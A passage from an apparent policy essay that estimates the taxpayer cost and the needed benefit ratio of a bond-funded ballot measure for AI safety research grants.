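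Later work has not settled these questions for research funding. The EA Forum's entry on initiatives lists Laura Duffy's 2023 cost-effectiveness analysis, but it covers farm animals. According to the entry, estimates are more reliable in areas with many past initiatives, such as electoral reform, and AI safety has had none.

### The cost to taxpayers

A sponsor can treat the bond as free money because taxpayers would repay it. If the measure passed, they would pay about $3.3 billion after inflation for the research that $450 million in direct grants would fund, or about 14 cents of useful funding per dollar. With a 35 percent chance of passing, the expected cost to taxpayers is about $1.2 billion, 19 times the campaign's budget.

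The programme could still be worthwhile for them, but only if a dollar given directly to AI safety research does more than seven times as much good as a dollar of the state's other spending. Under the optimistic inputs, with 80 percent of the money additional and a state-granted dollar worth 70 cents, it would only have to do twice as much good. This calculation slightly understates the programme's value because it leaves out whatever good donors do with the money the state frees up.

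Some people who worry about AI would easily accept a ratio of seven, since they think a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe is worth more than almost anything else a government buys. A voter who thinks AI safety grants do three times as much good as school spending should vote no if the middle estimate is right and yes if the optimistic one is.
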